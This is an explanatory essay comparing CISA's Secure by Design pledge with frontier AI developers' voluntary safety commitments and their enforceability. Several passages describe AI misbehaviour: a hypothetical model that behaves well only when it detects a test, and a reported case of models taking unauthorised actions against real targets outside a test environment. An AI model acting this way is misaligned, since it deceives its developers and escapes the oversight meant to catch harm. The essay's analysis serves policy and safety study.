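# CISA's Secure by Design Pledge Compared with Frontier AI Developers' Voluntary Safety Commitments

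## Why governments ask companies for voluntary safety promises

A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise to a government or to the public. Breaking it does not in itself carry a legal penalty. Since 2023, two groups of companies have made such pledges about the safety of their products. Software makers made theirs to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) under its Secure by Design programme. Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, made theirs to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul.

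A government may ask companies for voluntary safety promises because one of its agencies wants a change it has no power to order. A government that could ask its legislature for that power may not want it, or may want something in place while it waits. Voluntary measures also have advantages. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) credit them with letting firms try different ways of meeting a goal and with working across countries whose legal systems differ.

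### What CISA can order, and what it can only ask for

CISA defends the civilian side of the federal government against cyberattack. Under a 2018 statute, it also coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals. Private firms own most of that infrastructure. In *CISA Director Easterly's remarks at the Atlantic Council*, Jen Easterly, then head of the agency, said that CISA "is not a regulator" and called it "a partnership agency".

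CISA can issue orders, but only to other parts of the government. Its *Cybersecurity Directives* page describes orders that require action from certain federal agencies in the civilian executive branch. One such order, from 2026, gave those agencies three days to patch their most dangerous vulnerabilities. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch". So although CISA can order an agency to install a patch, it cannot order the software's maker to ship software that needs fewer patches.

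A rule that CISA has proposed under a 2022 law would be a partial exception. It would require reporting of cyber incidents and cover all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, though the rule was not yet final when that paper was written. Even if it takes effect, the rule would govern what happens after a break-in, not how companies write code.

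CISA used the influence it had to promote Secure by Design. Easterly (2023) set out the argument in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 February. She described foreign hackers and criminals as a symptom and unsafe products as the cause. Makers release products with known kinds of defect, she argued, because they put cost, features and speed to market ahead of safety. After a break-in, people blame the customer who failed to install a patch and seldom ask why the product needed so many. Easterly compared this to the first half of the twentieth century, when Americans blamed car crashes on bad drivers and paid little attention to the design of cars. She argued that makers should carry the burden of security because they are far better placed to do so than a school district or a small business.

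In April 2023, CISA and nine other American and foreign agencies made the case in a white paper. CISA linked the paper to the new National Cybersecurity Strategy, in which the White House had said that end users bear too much of the burden of cybersecurity. A second edition followed in October, which CISA said had the backing of eight more countries and international organisations.

The argument rests partly on the age of the defects. Easterly's *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* cites a list of 13 "unforgivable" software defects that MITRE, a corporation that works for the US government, drew up in 2007. Ten of them were still on MITRE's list of the most dangerous weaknesses in 2024. SC Media's *CISA urges software vendors to adopt secure by design practices* reports that CISA later reviewed the flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 and 2025 and attributed their persistence more to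 company culture and working habits than to technical difficulty. If that is right, software makers know how to fix the problem but have lacked a reason to.

In her 2023 speech, Easterly listed several ways government could give companies a reason to make safer products. It could use its purchasing power, or pass laws to stop makers from disclaiming liability in their contracts. She called regulation one tool, though "not a panacea". Near the end of the list was a "signaling role", in which government praises firms that do well. The pledge CISA launched fourteen months later is closest to this role, which is the mildest option on the list and one that an agency without regulatory power could use on its own.

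### Hidden defects

Some security failings are easy to see. Anyone who logs in to a service knows whether it asks for multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, and the company can count how many users have turned it on. In her 2023 speech, Easterly reported that 95% of Apple's iCloud users had done so, compared with fewer than 3% of Twitter's. But buyers cannot see a hidden defect in ordinary use, and the maker may not see it either.

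The standard software example is a memory-safety error. Suppose a program reserves memory for a name of up to 64 characters. In older languages such as C, nothing automatically stops the program from accepting 80. The extra 16 characters overwrite whatever is stored next in memory, which may be the address of the next instruction the program will run. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can take over the machine. Customers with names of ordinary length never trigger the error, so the program works for them for years.

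Around two-thirds of known software vulnerabilities belong to this family, according to Easterly, and newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them. The family is also old, and *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) marks the thirtieth anniversary of a well-known hacker's article on how to exploit such errors. Zabierek and Lord, who used to lead Secure by Design at CISA, observe that the defects AI tools now find have been "sitting in shipping code for years".

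In 2026, it became clearer how many years a flaw can go unnoticed. Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws unknown to the software's developers. It reported thousands, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually strong security. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* also reports a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video. Not every long-lived flaw is a memory-safety error. But the source code of both programs had been public the whole time, so a diligent buyer would probably have done no better than the developers at finding these flaws.

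The AI counterpart is a model that behaves well only when tested. A developer might put ten thousand dangerous requests to a new model and see it refuse them all. But if training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may have learned to behave well only in those situations, and may comply with the same requests in the middle of a long piece of real work. Such a model would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. The developer's tests would not reveal the problem, and neither would a buyer's trial, because it also looks like a test.

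This is worse than the software case in one respect, because looking for the problem in the imagined model alters the result, whereas a memory-safety error stays in place and a better search may find it. Even when testers observe bad conduct, they may not learn its cause. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models against real people and organisations during security tests in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Its researchers still could not fully explain why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

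Buyers do not pay extra for security they cannot see. In a made-up example, two firms sell the same accounting program for $100 a year. One firm spends an extra $10 per customer on removing memory-safety errors and raises its price to $110. The errors in the other program cost each customer an average of $30 a year in break-ins. A customer who knew all this would buy the safer program, since the other one really costs $130. But customers see only the prices, and perhaps brochures from both firms promising "enterprise-grade security", so they buy the cheaper program. The first firm can then either absorb the $10 or stop removing the errors.

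The losses from a break-in are spread over many people and many years. Some fall on people who never chose the product, such as a patient whose hospital has to cancel an operation. Contracts often let the maker disclaim liability for its customers' losses.

A pledge might help buyers who can't judge a product's safety themselves, because they can see whether a company has signed. It helps only if signing and keeping the promise is harder for a careless company than for a careful one. If both can sign easily and nobody checks whether they keep the promise, buyers still have only the companies' marketing to compare.

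### The promises, 2023 to 2026

The first AI promises came before CISA's pledge. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden White House on eight commitments covering the safety, security and trustworthiness of their models. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. Wang and colleagues note that the companies meant to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and that nobody undid the commitments when the government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

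CISA launched the Secure by Design pledge on 8 May 2024, when the first companies signed it (ITPro, *Software vendors are flocking to CISA’s Secure by Design Pledge*). The 68 signatories CISA listed promised to work towards measurable progress on seven security goals over the following year. They included Amazon's cloud division, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Scale AI, which had now made voluntary promises on both software security and AI safety. More than 250 companies had signed by the time Easterly wrote her later post on the programme.

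Later that month, at the AI summit in Seoul, frontier AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which centre on published policies for handling severe risks from their models.

Secure by Design has since lost some of its backing. Zabierek and Lord left CISA, and the agency told Cybersecurity Dive that its approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. One person close to the project told the same outlet that CISA might renew the pledge without giving it enough resources. The name was still in use in July 2026, when Butera described new guidance as support for the initiative, according to Jamison (2026) in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*.

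In August 2026, a group of leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a framework under which they can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework. That makes it an odd promise, since the public cannot know what the companies agreed to.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control over frontier models, from a company's own monitoring up to an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, described it as morally binding. Basu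 (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, bluntly summarised its terms as "police yourselves". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists both among those who did not sign. Their companies had been among the first seven in 2023.

### Three views of what a pledge does

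Easterly holds the most hopeful view, that pledges speed up improvement through shared norms. Each new signatory, she wrote in her post on the programme, creates "a ripple effect that raises the standard across the industry". The pressure to improve comes from customers as well as rivals. CISA gave buyers questions to put to their suppliers, and a supplier that has signed should have better answers. Her favourite comparison, with car safety, fits this view a little awkwardly. Cars became safer after Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* drew public attention to their design, but Easterly grants that regulation played a significant part.

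The opposing view is that pledges without penalties change little. Wang and colleagues come closest to holding it, though they present it as a danger and recommend better-written commitments. They point out that without penalties, a company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, keep only part of its promise, or act in ways that no outsider can verify. A signature may still give the public the illusion of significant action. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, takes a harder line. In a post that Nolan quotes, it said of the unpublished August framework, "This is not a handshake deal with tech companies."

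The third view is that a pledge is a step toward law. OpenAI may hold this view, since its *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of a national system for frontier safety. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the blueprint to 2 June 2026 and describes a proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The signatories of the September accord also acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. This view needs some care when a signatory puts it forward, because a developer has an interest in a law that requires what it already does.

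The third view is compatible with either of the others, since a pledge could serve as the first draft of a statute even if it changed nothing at the firms that signed it. The first two views make conflicting predictions. If shared norms are enough to change companies' behavior, companies should improve faster after a pledge than they otherwise would have, perhaps including some that never signed. If it takes penalties to change their behavior, signatories should mostly continue as before and report what they were already doing.

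Anyone judging a particular pledge therefore needs to answer five questions in order, because each depends on the ones before it.

1. What exactly did the company promise, and could anyone tell whether it had kept its word?
2. What do the company's own reports and outside reviewers show? Some of this evidence will be process measures, which record what the firm did, and some will be outcome measures, which record whether its products became safer.
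3. How much of the improvement would have happened without the pledge? Whatever remains is the pledge's added effect.
4. Does the promise reach hidden defects, or only the failings that customers and reviewers can already see?
5. What should follow when a company misses its promise, or rewrites it?

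## What the Secure by Design pledge asks software makers to do

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* is a short document with seven goals. Each goal has a core criterion that signatories promise to work towards. CISA explains why each goal matters and, for most goals, lists ways to meet the criterion and show progress. These lists are suggestions, because companies have "the discretion to decide how best they can meet and demonstrate" the criteria.

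CISA chose the goals in response to threats it had been seeing, according to GovTech's *More Software Companies Sign Federal Secure by Design Pledge*. Zabierek, then at the agency, told GovTech that CISA wanted to prevent "well-known, well-understood, easily identified defects" and help customers see more of what intruders do. So the pledge mostly concerns problems the industry already knows how to avoid.

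### The seven goals

The last column of this table shows whether the proof CISA suggests is a process measure or an outcome measure.

| Goal | What the company should show within a year | Proof CISA suggests | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Actions that measurably increase the use of MFA across its products | Figures for MFA use over time; a blog post on progress, such as turning MFA on by default; work on MFA standards | Outcome for the figures, process for the rest |
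| Default passwords | Measurable progress towards reducing them | The number of products that have them over time; the number of customers who have moved off them; a blog post | Outcome for the counts, process for the post |
| Vulnerability classes | Actions towards enabling a significant, measurable reduction in at least one class | A blog post on the year's work, which may trace the causes of the company's CVEs over time; a roadmap | Outcome for the trend in causes, process for the roadmap |
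| Security patches | Actions that measurably increase customers' installation of patches | The share of users on each version over time; a blog post on what the company did | Outcome for the shares, process for the post |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | A published policy that meets four conditions | The policy; a machine-readable version; blog posts on lessons learned | Process |
| CVE records | Accurate codes for cause and product in every record, and prompt CVEs for serious flaws | The completed records; a public policy on when the company issues a CVE | Process |
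| Evidence of intrusions | A measurable increase in customers' ability to gather evidence | Published policies on logs and how long the company keeps them; a roadmap for better logs | Process |

The word "outcome" slightly overstates what the MFA and patch figures measure, which is customers' behaviour. Customers who use MFA and install patches are harder to break into, but no goal involves counting break-ins. For both goals, CISA also lets companies choose whether to show a change in customers' behaviour or a change in the product, such as turning on MFA by default.

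A default password is the same on every copy of a product when it ships, so anyone who knows it can try it on any copy. GovTech reports that attackers linked to Iran used default passwords to get into equipment at several American water facilities. A maker can prevent this by giving each copy its own random password, or by requiring the installer to choose a strong one before the product will run.

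SQL injection is one of the vulnerability classes CISA names. Suppose a program inserts whatever a user types in a surname field into a database command. An attacker can type part of a command instead of a surname, and the database will run it and perhaps return every customer's record. A parametrised query sends the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as an instruction. A company that requires all its programmers to write queries this way can prevent most of these errors without having to find and fix each one.

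Under the CVE goal, each record needs a CWE code for the type of mistake and a CPE code for the affected product. Companies must also promptly issue CVEs for critical or high-impact flaws, but only if customers have to act to install a patch or attackers are already exploiting the flaw. A cloud company that fixes a flaw on its own servers before anyone exploits it doesn't have to issue a CVE. Jack Cable, a CISA adviser who helped lead the programme, said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that some signatories had also committed to issuing CVEs for cloud flaws.

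Evidence of intrusions mostly means logs, a product's records of who signed in, what they changed and which data they opened. GovTech describes a Chinese break-in to federal officials' Microsoft Outlook accounts. An agency that had paid extra for logs detected it, while some customers who had not paid were unsure whether they were victims. CISA suggests that software makers include such logs in the basic version of a product and that cloud companies keep them for a set time, such as six months, at no extra charge.

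### How much a signatory owes

A company that signs the pledge promises "a good-faith effort to work towards the goals" over the following year. This softens all seven goals, because a company can try honestly, fall short and still keep its promise. To prove that a company broke the promise, a critic would have to show that it had not really tried, and most of the evidence for that, such as budgets and staff time, is inside the company.

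CISA's request to publish is firmer for companies that make measurable progress on a goal than for those that don't. A company that makes such progress "should publicly document" how, within a year of signing. CISA only encourages a company that hasn't made progress to tell the agency what it tried and what difficulties it met, and to publish its approach so that others can learn.

Suppose two signatories publish nothing about patches. One did nothing all year, while the other spent six months on automatic updates, found that they crashed its customers' older machines, and explained this to CISA in a letter. Only the second company has done what the pledge asks, but a customer can't tell which company did.

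Cable described the promise more strictly, telling The Record that companies were committing to show the public, within a year, how they had made measurable progress on the goals, and that it would be evident if a company published nothing. His version fits the wording of the goals, most of which ask a company to "demonstrate" something, but it fits the introduction less well, because the introduction allows for companies that make no measurable progress. A customer can reasonably hold a supplier to Cable's version, but the supplier can cite the introduction in response.

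The year runs from the day each company signs. Companies that signed at the launch had until 8 May 2025, while a company that signed in November 2024 had until the following November. Counting how many signatories kept the promise therefore means working out a separate deadline for each of more than 250 companies. Companies do not have to complete all the goals within the year. Zabierek told GovTech that CISA had no date in mind for completing them, and that doing so could take years. Moving away from programming languages that allow memory-safety errors, for example, is much harder than eliminating cross-site scripting, a common flaw in websites.

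Companies can also choose whether to act on all their products or to address some first and publish a roadmap for the others. A company with twenty products could begin with the newest two, which are probably the easiest to change and may have the fewest customers. A buyer who hears that a supplier has made progress should ask which products have improved.

The pledge covers enterprise software, meaning software and cloud services sold to organisations. It leaves out consumer products and physical products such as internet-connected devices, although companies may include them. In *CISA secure by design pledge endorsed by dozens*, McKay (2024) quotes Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who objected to this limit, saying that software is increasingly part of the physical systems people depend on, "from Tesla to the electrical grid". The limit makes the water facilities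 an awkward example for CISA, because the attackers got into physical equipment, and on a plain reading its maker could sign the pledge and leave that equipment out.

Under the pledge, a company that already meets a goal should publicly describe how. CISA welcomes further effort but does not ask for it. Some signatories could therefore satisfy much of the pledge without changing anything, which matters when measuring its added effect. Claroty, a security company, said in CISA's *Statements of Support for the Secure by Design Pledge* that it "already meets or exceeds most of these goals", though it also promised further improvements.

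Jim Richberg's *Secure by Design* explains that CISA and the companies that helped it agreed on an "all or nothing" pledge, so signatories must sign up for every goal. Richberg, an executive at the security company Fortinet, took part in the drafting. The rule is weaker than it sounds because the instructions about publishing apply to each goal separately. A company could make progress on four goals, privately explain to CISA its difficulties with the other three, and still have kept its promise.

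The pledge is "voluntary and not legally binding", and CISA does not check whether companies keep it. It therefore relies on their good faith, as the title of the newsletter Resilient Cyber's goal-by-goal reading, *A Digital Scouts Honor*, suggests.

### Which goals an outsider can check

The disclosure-policy goal is the strictest. The policy must authorise members of the public to test the company's products, promise not to pursue or recommend legal action against people who follow it in good faith, give them a clear way to report flaws, and allow them to publish what they find in line with accepted practice. Anyone can check the company's website for these four things, though they can't tell from the policy whether anyone at the company reads the reports. A company has not met the goal if its policy invites reports but doesn't mention legal action, or if the policy covers only the company's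 website and not its products. Readers may need some judgement to decide whether the rules on publication follow accepted practice, but in most cases it will be clear whether the company has met the goal.

CVE records are public, so an outsider can count how many of a company's records lack a CWE code. Cable said that CISA was working on measuring this itself. But judging whether a code is accurate takes some expertise, and no outsider can count the flaws for which a company should have issued a CVE but didn't.

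For the other goals, outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to publish. Only the company knows how many of its customers use MFA. Cable said there was no single source of data on default passwords or the reduction of vulnerability classes, and that CISA was relying on companies' public documents for these.

The pledge also sets no minimum size for any improvement. Raising MFA use from 20% to 21% counts as a measurable increase, as does raising it to 90%. A company doesn't have to publish its starting figure when it signs, although a report that gives figures over time would reveal it.

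The vulnerability-class goal is the loosest, although its aim may be the most ambitious. A company has to show only "actions taken towards enabling" a significant reduction in one class of vulnerability, which it chooses itself. The reduction need not have happened by the end of the year, or even be possible yet. The company need only have done something that should help make it possible, so a training course for programmers might be enough.

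Even when a company publishes figures on a vulnerability class, readers may not be able to tell whether it is making progress. CISA warns that a company working to reduce a class may report more CVEs at first, and says this should count as success if the class shrinks in the long run. That is sensible, because a more thorough search finds more flaws. But suppose a company reports 10 SQL injection flaws in the year before it signs the pledge and 25 in the year after. It may have searched its old code thoroughly for the first time, or its programmers may have kept making the same mistake. A fall from 25 to 10 would also be ambiguous, since the company may have stopped looking. To tell these cases apart, readers would need to know when programmers wrote the faulty code and how hard the company searched, and the pledge does not require companies to disclose either.

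The CVE goal helps a little here. Once every record has an accurate CWE code, outsiders can count a company's published flaws by class, even if the company doesn't write a report. They would need several years of records, because a single year wouldn't show much.

### The least a company could do

Suppose a company sells two cloud services to employers, one for payroll and one for scheduling shifts. It wants to claim it has met all seven goals with as little work as possible. It could do the following.

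1. For MFA, it adds a banner to the scheduling service that reminds administrators to turn MFA on. CISA lists such reminders among its suggestions. The share of administrators who use MFA rises from 20% to 22%, and the company reports this in a blog post.
2. For default passwords, it writes in the same post that its services have never had any, because customers choose their own password when they open an account.
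3. For vulnerability classes, it picks SQL injection and publishes a plan to rewrite its database queries over three years. It rewrites none of them in the first year.
4. For patches, it explains that it updates its own servers, so customers have nothing to install. This was already true before it signed.
5. For the disclosure policy, it adapts the template that CISA provides and puts the result on its website.
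6. For CVE records, it publishes a policy on when it will issue a CVE. It knows of no attacks on its services, and its customers never need to install a patch, so it issues none. It has no incomplete records because it has no records.
7. For evidence of intrusions, it publishes a plan to add a log of who has opened which payroll record.

A small team could probably finish this work, which consists of one banner, two policies and a few pages of other writing, in a few weeks. Only the disclosure policy restricts the company much, since under it the company lets strangers test its services and promises not to sue them. But if the payroll service had an SQL injection flaw on the day the company signed, an attacker could probably still use it a year later to copy every employee's salary and bank details.

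The company can defend counting a plan for a log toward the evidence goal, because CISA lists a roadmap for better logging among its examples of measurable progress. Someone could still object that the plan doesn't yet give customers any new ability, while the goal asks for "a measurable increase in the ability for customers to gather evidence", as ReversingLabs, a security company, quotes it in a blog post on the pledge. Someone could also object that a company that could easily have rewritten its queries, but chose to publish a plan instead, was not acting in good faith. I think most readers would agree if they knew the company's motives, but from outside, its first year would look the same as that of a company that had just begun a serious three-year project.

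CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to what companies have published, but includes a notice that inclusion does not mean CISA attests to the security of any product.

### How industry helped to write the pledge

The companies expected to keep the pledge helped write it. In CISA's collection of supporting statements, Cisco says that CISA developed the pledge "collaboratively" with leading technology companies. A NetApp executive, who chaired the information technology industry's council for working with the government on infrastructure protection, thanks CISA for its partnership in developing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Announcing the Winners of the Second Annual Cyber Policy Awards* (2025) lists two industry representatives, Richberg and Taylor Roberts, alongside Zabierek, Cable and Lord as winners of a prize for Secure by Design. According to Schwartz and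 O'Grady, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, also worked with CISA after the pledge's initial release and was happy that the agency took feedback from industry.

Cable told The Record that CISA could succeed only if it thought the goals were ambitious enough and "companies felt comfortable committing to" them. CISA had little choice but to seek goals that companies would accept, because it can't order anyone to sign. Software makers also know better than CISA which changes they can make in a year. But companies are unlikely to feel comfortable with a goal they expect to miss, so the goals are probably closer to what they were already doing than CISA might have liked.

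Signatories defend the flexible goals mainly by saying that they suit companies of very different sizes. In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, Carl Windsor of Fortinet calls them "realistic for small IT firms to tackle" and says they still leave the largest companies room to improve. BlackBerry's Marjorie Dickman makes a similar point about companies at different levels of maturity. Cable noted that the signatories also ranged from makers of traditional software that customers run themselves to the largest cloud companies, and that some goals are easier for a cloud service. For example, a rule about how customers install patches hardly applies to a company whose customers don't install them.

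Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired a House subcommittee hearing on the programme in December 2024, says in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025) that the initiative "has worked because it has been voluntary". He says companies have adopted its principles at a speed and scale that suit their business, and warns that the government could lose their cooperation if it imposed requirements they could not meet.

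Critics say the goals are too low. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, told ReversingLabs that the controls in the pledge are "fairly basic", though he added that they all take time and money. Garbarino himself praised the signatories for raising the bar for "basic cybersecurity practices". Thielemann doubted that the pledge would change the whole industry or drive major decisions by security chiefs at signatory companies. If the goals are low so that small companies can join, the number of signatories also matters. Six months after the launch, Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro told The Record that the signatories were "a very small fraction of developers in the world".

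The pledge's loose wording worries me more than the complaint that its goals are basic. A goal can be within reach of small companies and still be specific. A disclosure policy is one of the most basic security measures, and a firm of ten people can publish one. It is also the easiest goal for outsiders to check. Reducing a whole class of vulnerabilities is far more ambitious, but it's hard to say what a company would have to do to fail at it.

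It can also leave companies free to choose their own targets. Okta, which sells login systems, told The Record that 91% of its customers' administrators used MFA and that it had set a target of 100% for administrators of its Workforce product. A smaller company might aim to go from 20% to 50%. CISA could have asked every signatory to publish a starting figure and a target when it signed. Some companies might have chosen easy targets, and others might not have signed, but customers would have known a year later whether each company had done what it said.

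## What frontier AI developers have promised

CISA's pledge gives a software maker seven goals and a year to work on them. Since 2023, frontier AI developers have signed three broadly similar public texts. Readers can compare these texts by who signed them, what a company has to do and by when, and what proof it must show and to whom.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the original seven companies in September 2023. All sixteen eventual signatories made the same eight promises.

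1. Have its own staff and outside experts try to make new models do harm before release, which the industry calls red-teaming.
2. Work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.
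4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop ways for people to tell when AI has made a picture, a video or a recording, such as a watermark.
6. Publish what its models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The promises about model weights and outside reports are fairly concrete. Companies promised to limit access to the weights to staff who need it for their jobs, and to set up a programme to detect insiders who might steal them. They also promised to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reports of weaknesses, or to add their AI systems to bounty programmes they already run. Anyone can check a company's website for a bounty programme, as they can for a vulnerability disclosure policy, but only the company knows who can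 access the weights. The promise to research AI's risks to society is much vaguer, and almost any company with a research department could claim to have kept it.

None of the eight promises has a deadline. This matters most for watermarks, because that promise covers only systems a company introduces after it has developed a watermark. A company that spends five years developing one can release unmarked image generators throughout that time without clearly breaking the promise.

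Only the promise to publish models' abilities and limits requires regular public reports. For each significant new model the promise covers, a company should describe the safety tests it ran, the model's main limitations and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. The company does not have to report publicly on how well it protects its model weights or what it has shared with other developers. Under CISA's pledge, by contrast, a company should publish any progress it has made on each goal.

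The promises that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which the text illustrates with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. It's unclear whether that frontier stays where it was in July 2023 or moves as companies release better models. Suppose a company releases a model in 2025 that easily beats GPT-4 but is slightly worse than a rival's. The company has promised a public report on that model only if the frontier is fixed, even though the model may be far more dangerous than any that existed when the company signed. Several of the promises also don't apply to a signatory that builds no frontier models.

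### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the summit they hosted in Seoul. Ten of the sixteen original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other six came from countries with no signatories to the White House commitments: Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Four more companies joined later, including Nvidia.

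The signatories repeated the eight White House promises in nearly the same words, as a list of current best practices. They then added a set of promises about severe risks, which they had to put into a published frontier safety framework. Each company promised to:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it;
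- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
- set out what it would do if a model reached a threshold, and continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below it;
- in the extreme case, where no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, not develop or deploy the model at all.

The last promise is the boldest in the three AI texts. A company that keeps it might have to abandon a model after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, while its competitors continue developing theirs.

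The companies had until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, which gave the original signatories almost nine months. Because they all had the same deadline, anyone could check on the day of the summit which companies had published. Publishing a framework proves only that a company has a policy, and outside reviewers later graded how good the policies were.

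The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out their frameworks. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal more sensitive commercial information than the benefit to society justifies, but they should still share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments, where appropriate. Each company decides when an exception applies. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help check their risk assessments and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this requirement by saying so.

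The main weakness of the Seoul text is that each company sets its own thresholds. Under the text, a company should take advice from trusted parties, explain how it chose each threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. These steps make a meaningless threshold harder to defend, but they don't rule one out. A developer could decide that a model is intolerable only if it could kill a million people without human help. The developer could explain that threshold, give an example and still release almost any model it was likely to build.

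It is also hard to tell whether a developer will keep a promise to stop at a threshold when its models have never come near one. CISA's goals don't have this problem, because a software maker has work to do from the day it signs.

### How an if-then promise works

A framework turns the Seoul promises into if-then rules. Each rule needs a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard the company must apply if it has. Developers favour such rules because nobody knows in advance which dangerous abilities a new model will have. Strict safeguards on every model would slow down harmless ones. A promise to add safeguards "when needed" would let the company decide what counts as needed once it had a product to sell.

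The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research. A model counts as High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with only basic training in a relevant field to create a known biological or chemical threat.

To check whether a model has reached the threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it can repeat on successive versions. If the results suggest that the model may be close, OpenAI can investigate further, for example by asking specialists to test how much the model helps them. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decide. Before releasing a High model, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a Critical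 model, it must also have them during development.

OpenAI applied the High rule in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as High. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and ran a fast filter that passed conversations about biology to a slower model, which judged whether the answer was dangerous. Users who kept making dangerous requests could lose their accounts.

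In this case the company was cautious and applied the safeguards before it was sure it had to, but the same rule would have allowed a less cautious decision. Suppose a developer asks 40 people with basic biology training to each write a plan for growing a dangerous virus. Half can use the new model, and half can use only the internet. Experts judge that nine of the 20 people with the model wrote a workable plan, compared with six of the 20 without it. The model may have helped, but a difference of three people in such a small trial could easily be luck. If the developer didn't decide beforehand how large a difference counts as "meaningful help", it has to decide whether this result qualifies when the launch date is near and a "yes" would mean months of extra work.

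The developer also decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous answers might satisfy one company and alarm another, since someone determined to get an answer can try 20 times. OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says publicly that it has done so and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This may be sensible if holding back one model would no longer protect anyone, but it makes a company's promise depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

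An if-then rule is still better than a general promise to be careful. Outsiders can read the threshold before the model exists, compare it with the test results, and ask why the company did or did not apply the safeguard, but only if the company publishes enough of the results.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists those who signed it with President Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. All six companies had joined the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the White House commitments of 2023.

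Under the accord, each company promises four layers of control over its frontier models.

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, during training as well as after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
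3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that this arrangement is common in other industries. Banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already use independent testing to manage risk, on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of whether their own controls work. The accord is the only one of the three AI texts in which every signatory promises to bring in an outside auditor. Under the Seoul text, a company only has to explain what role outsiders play.

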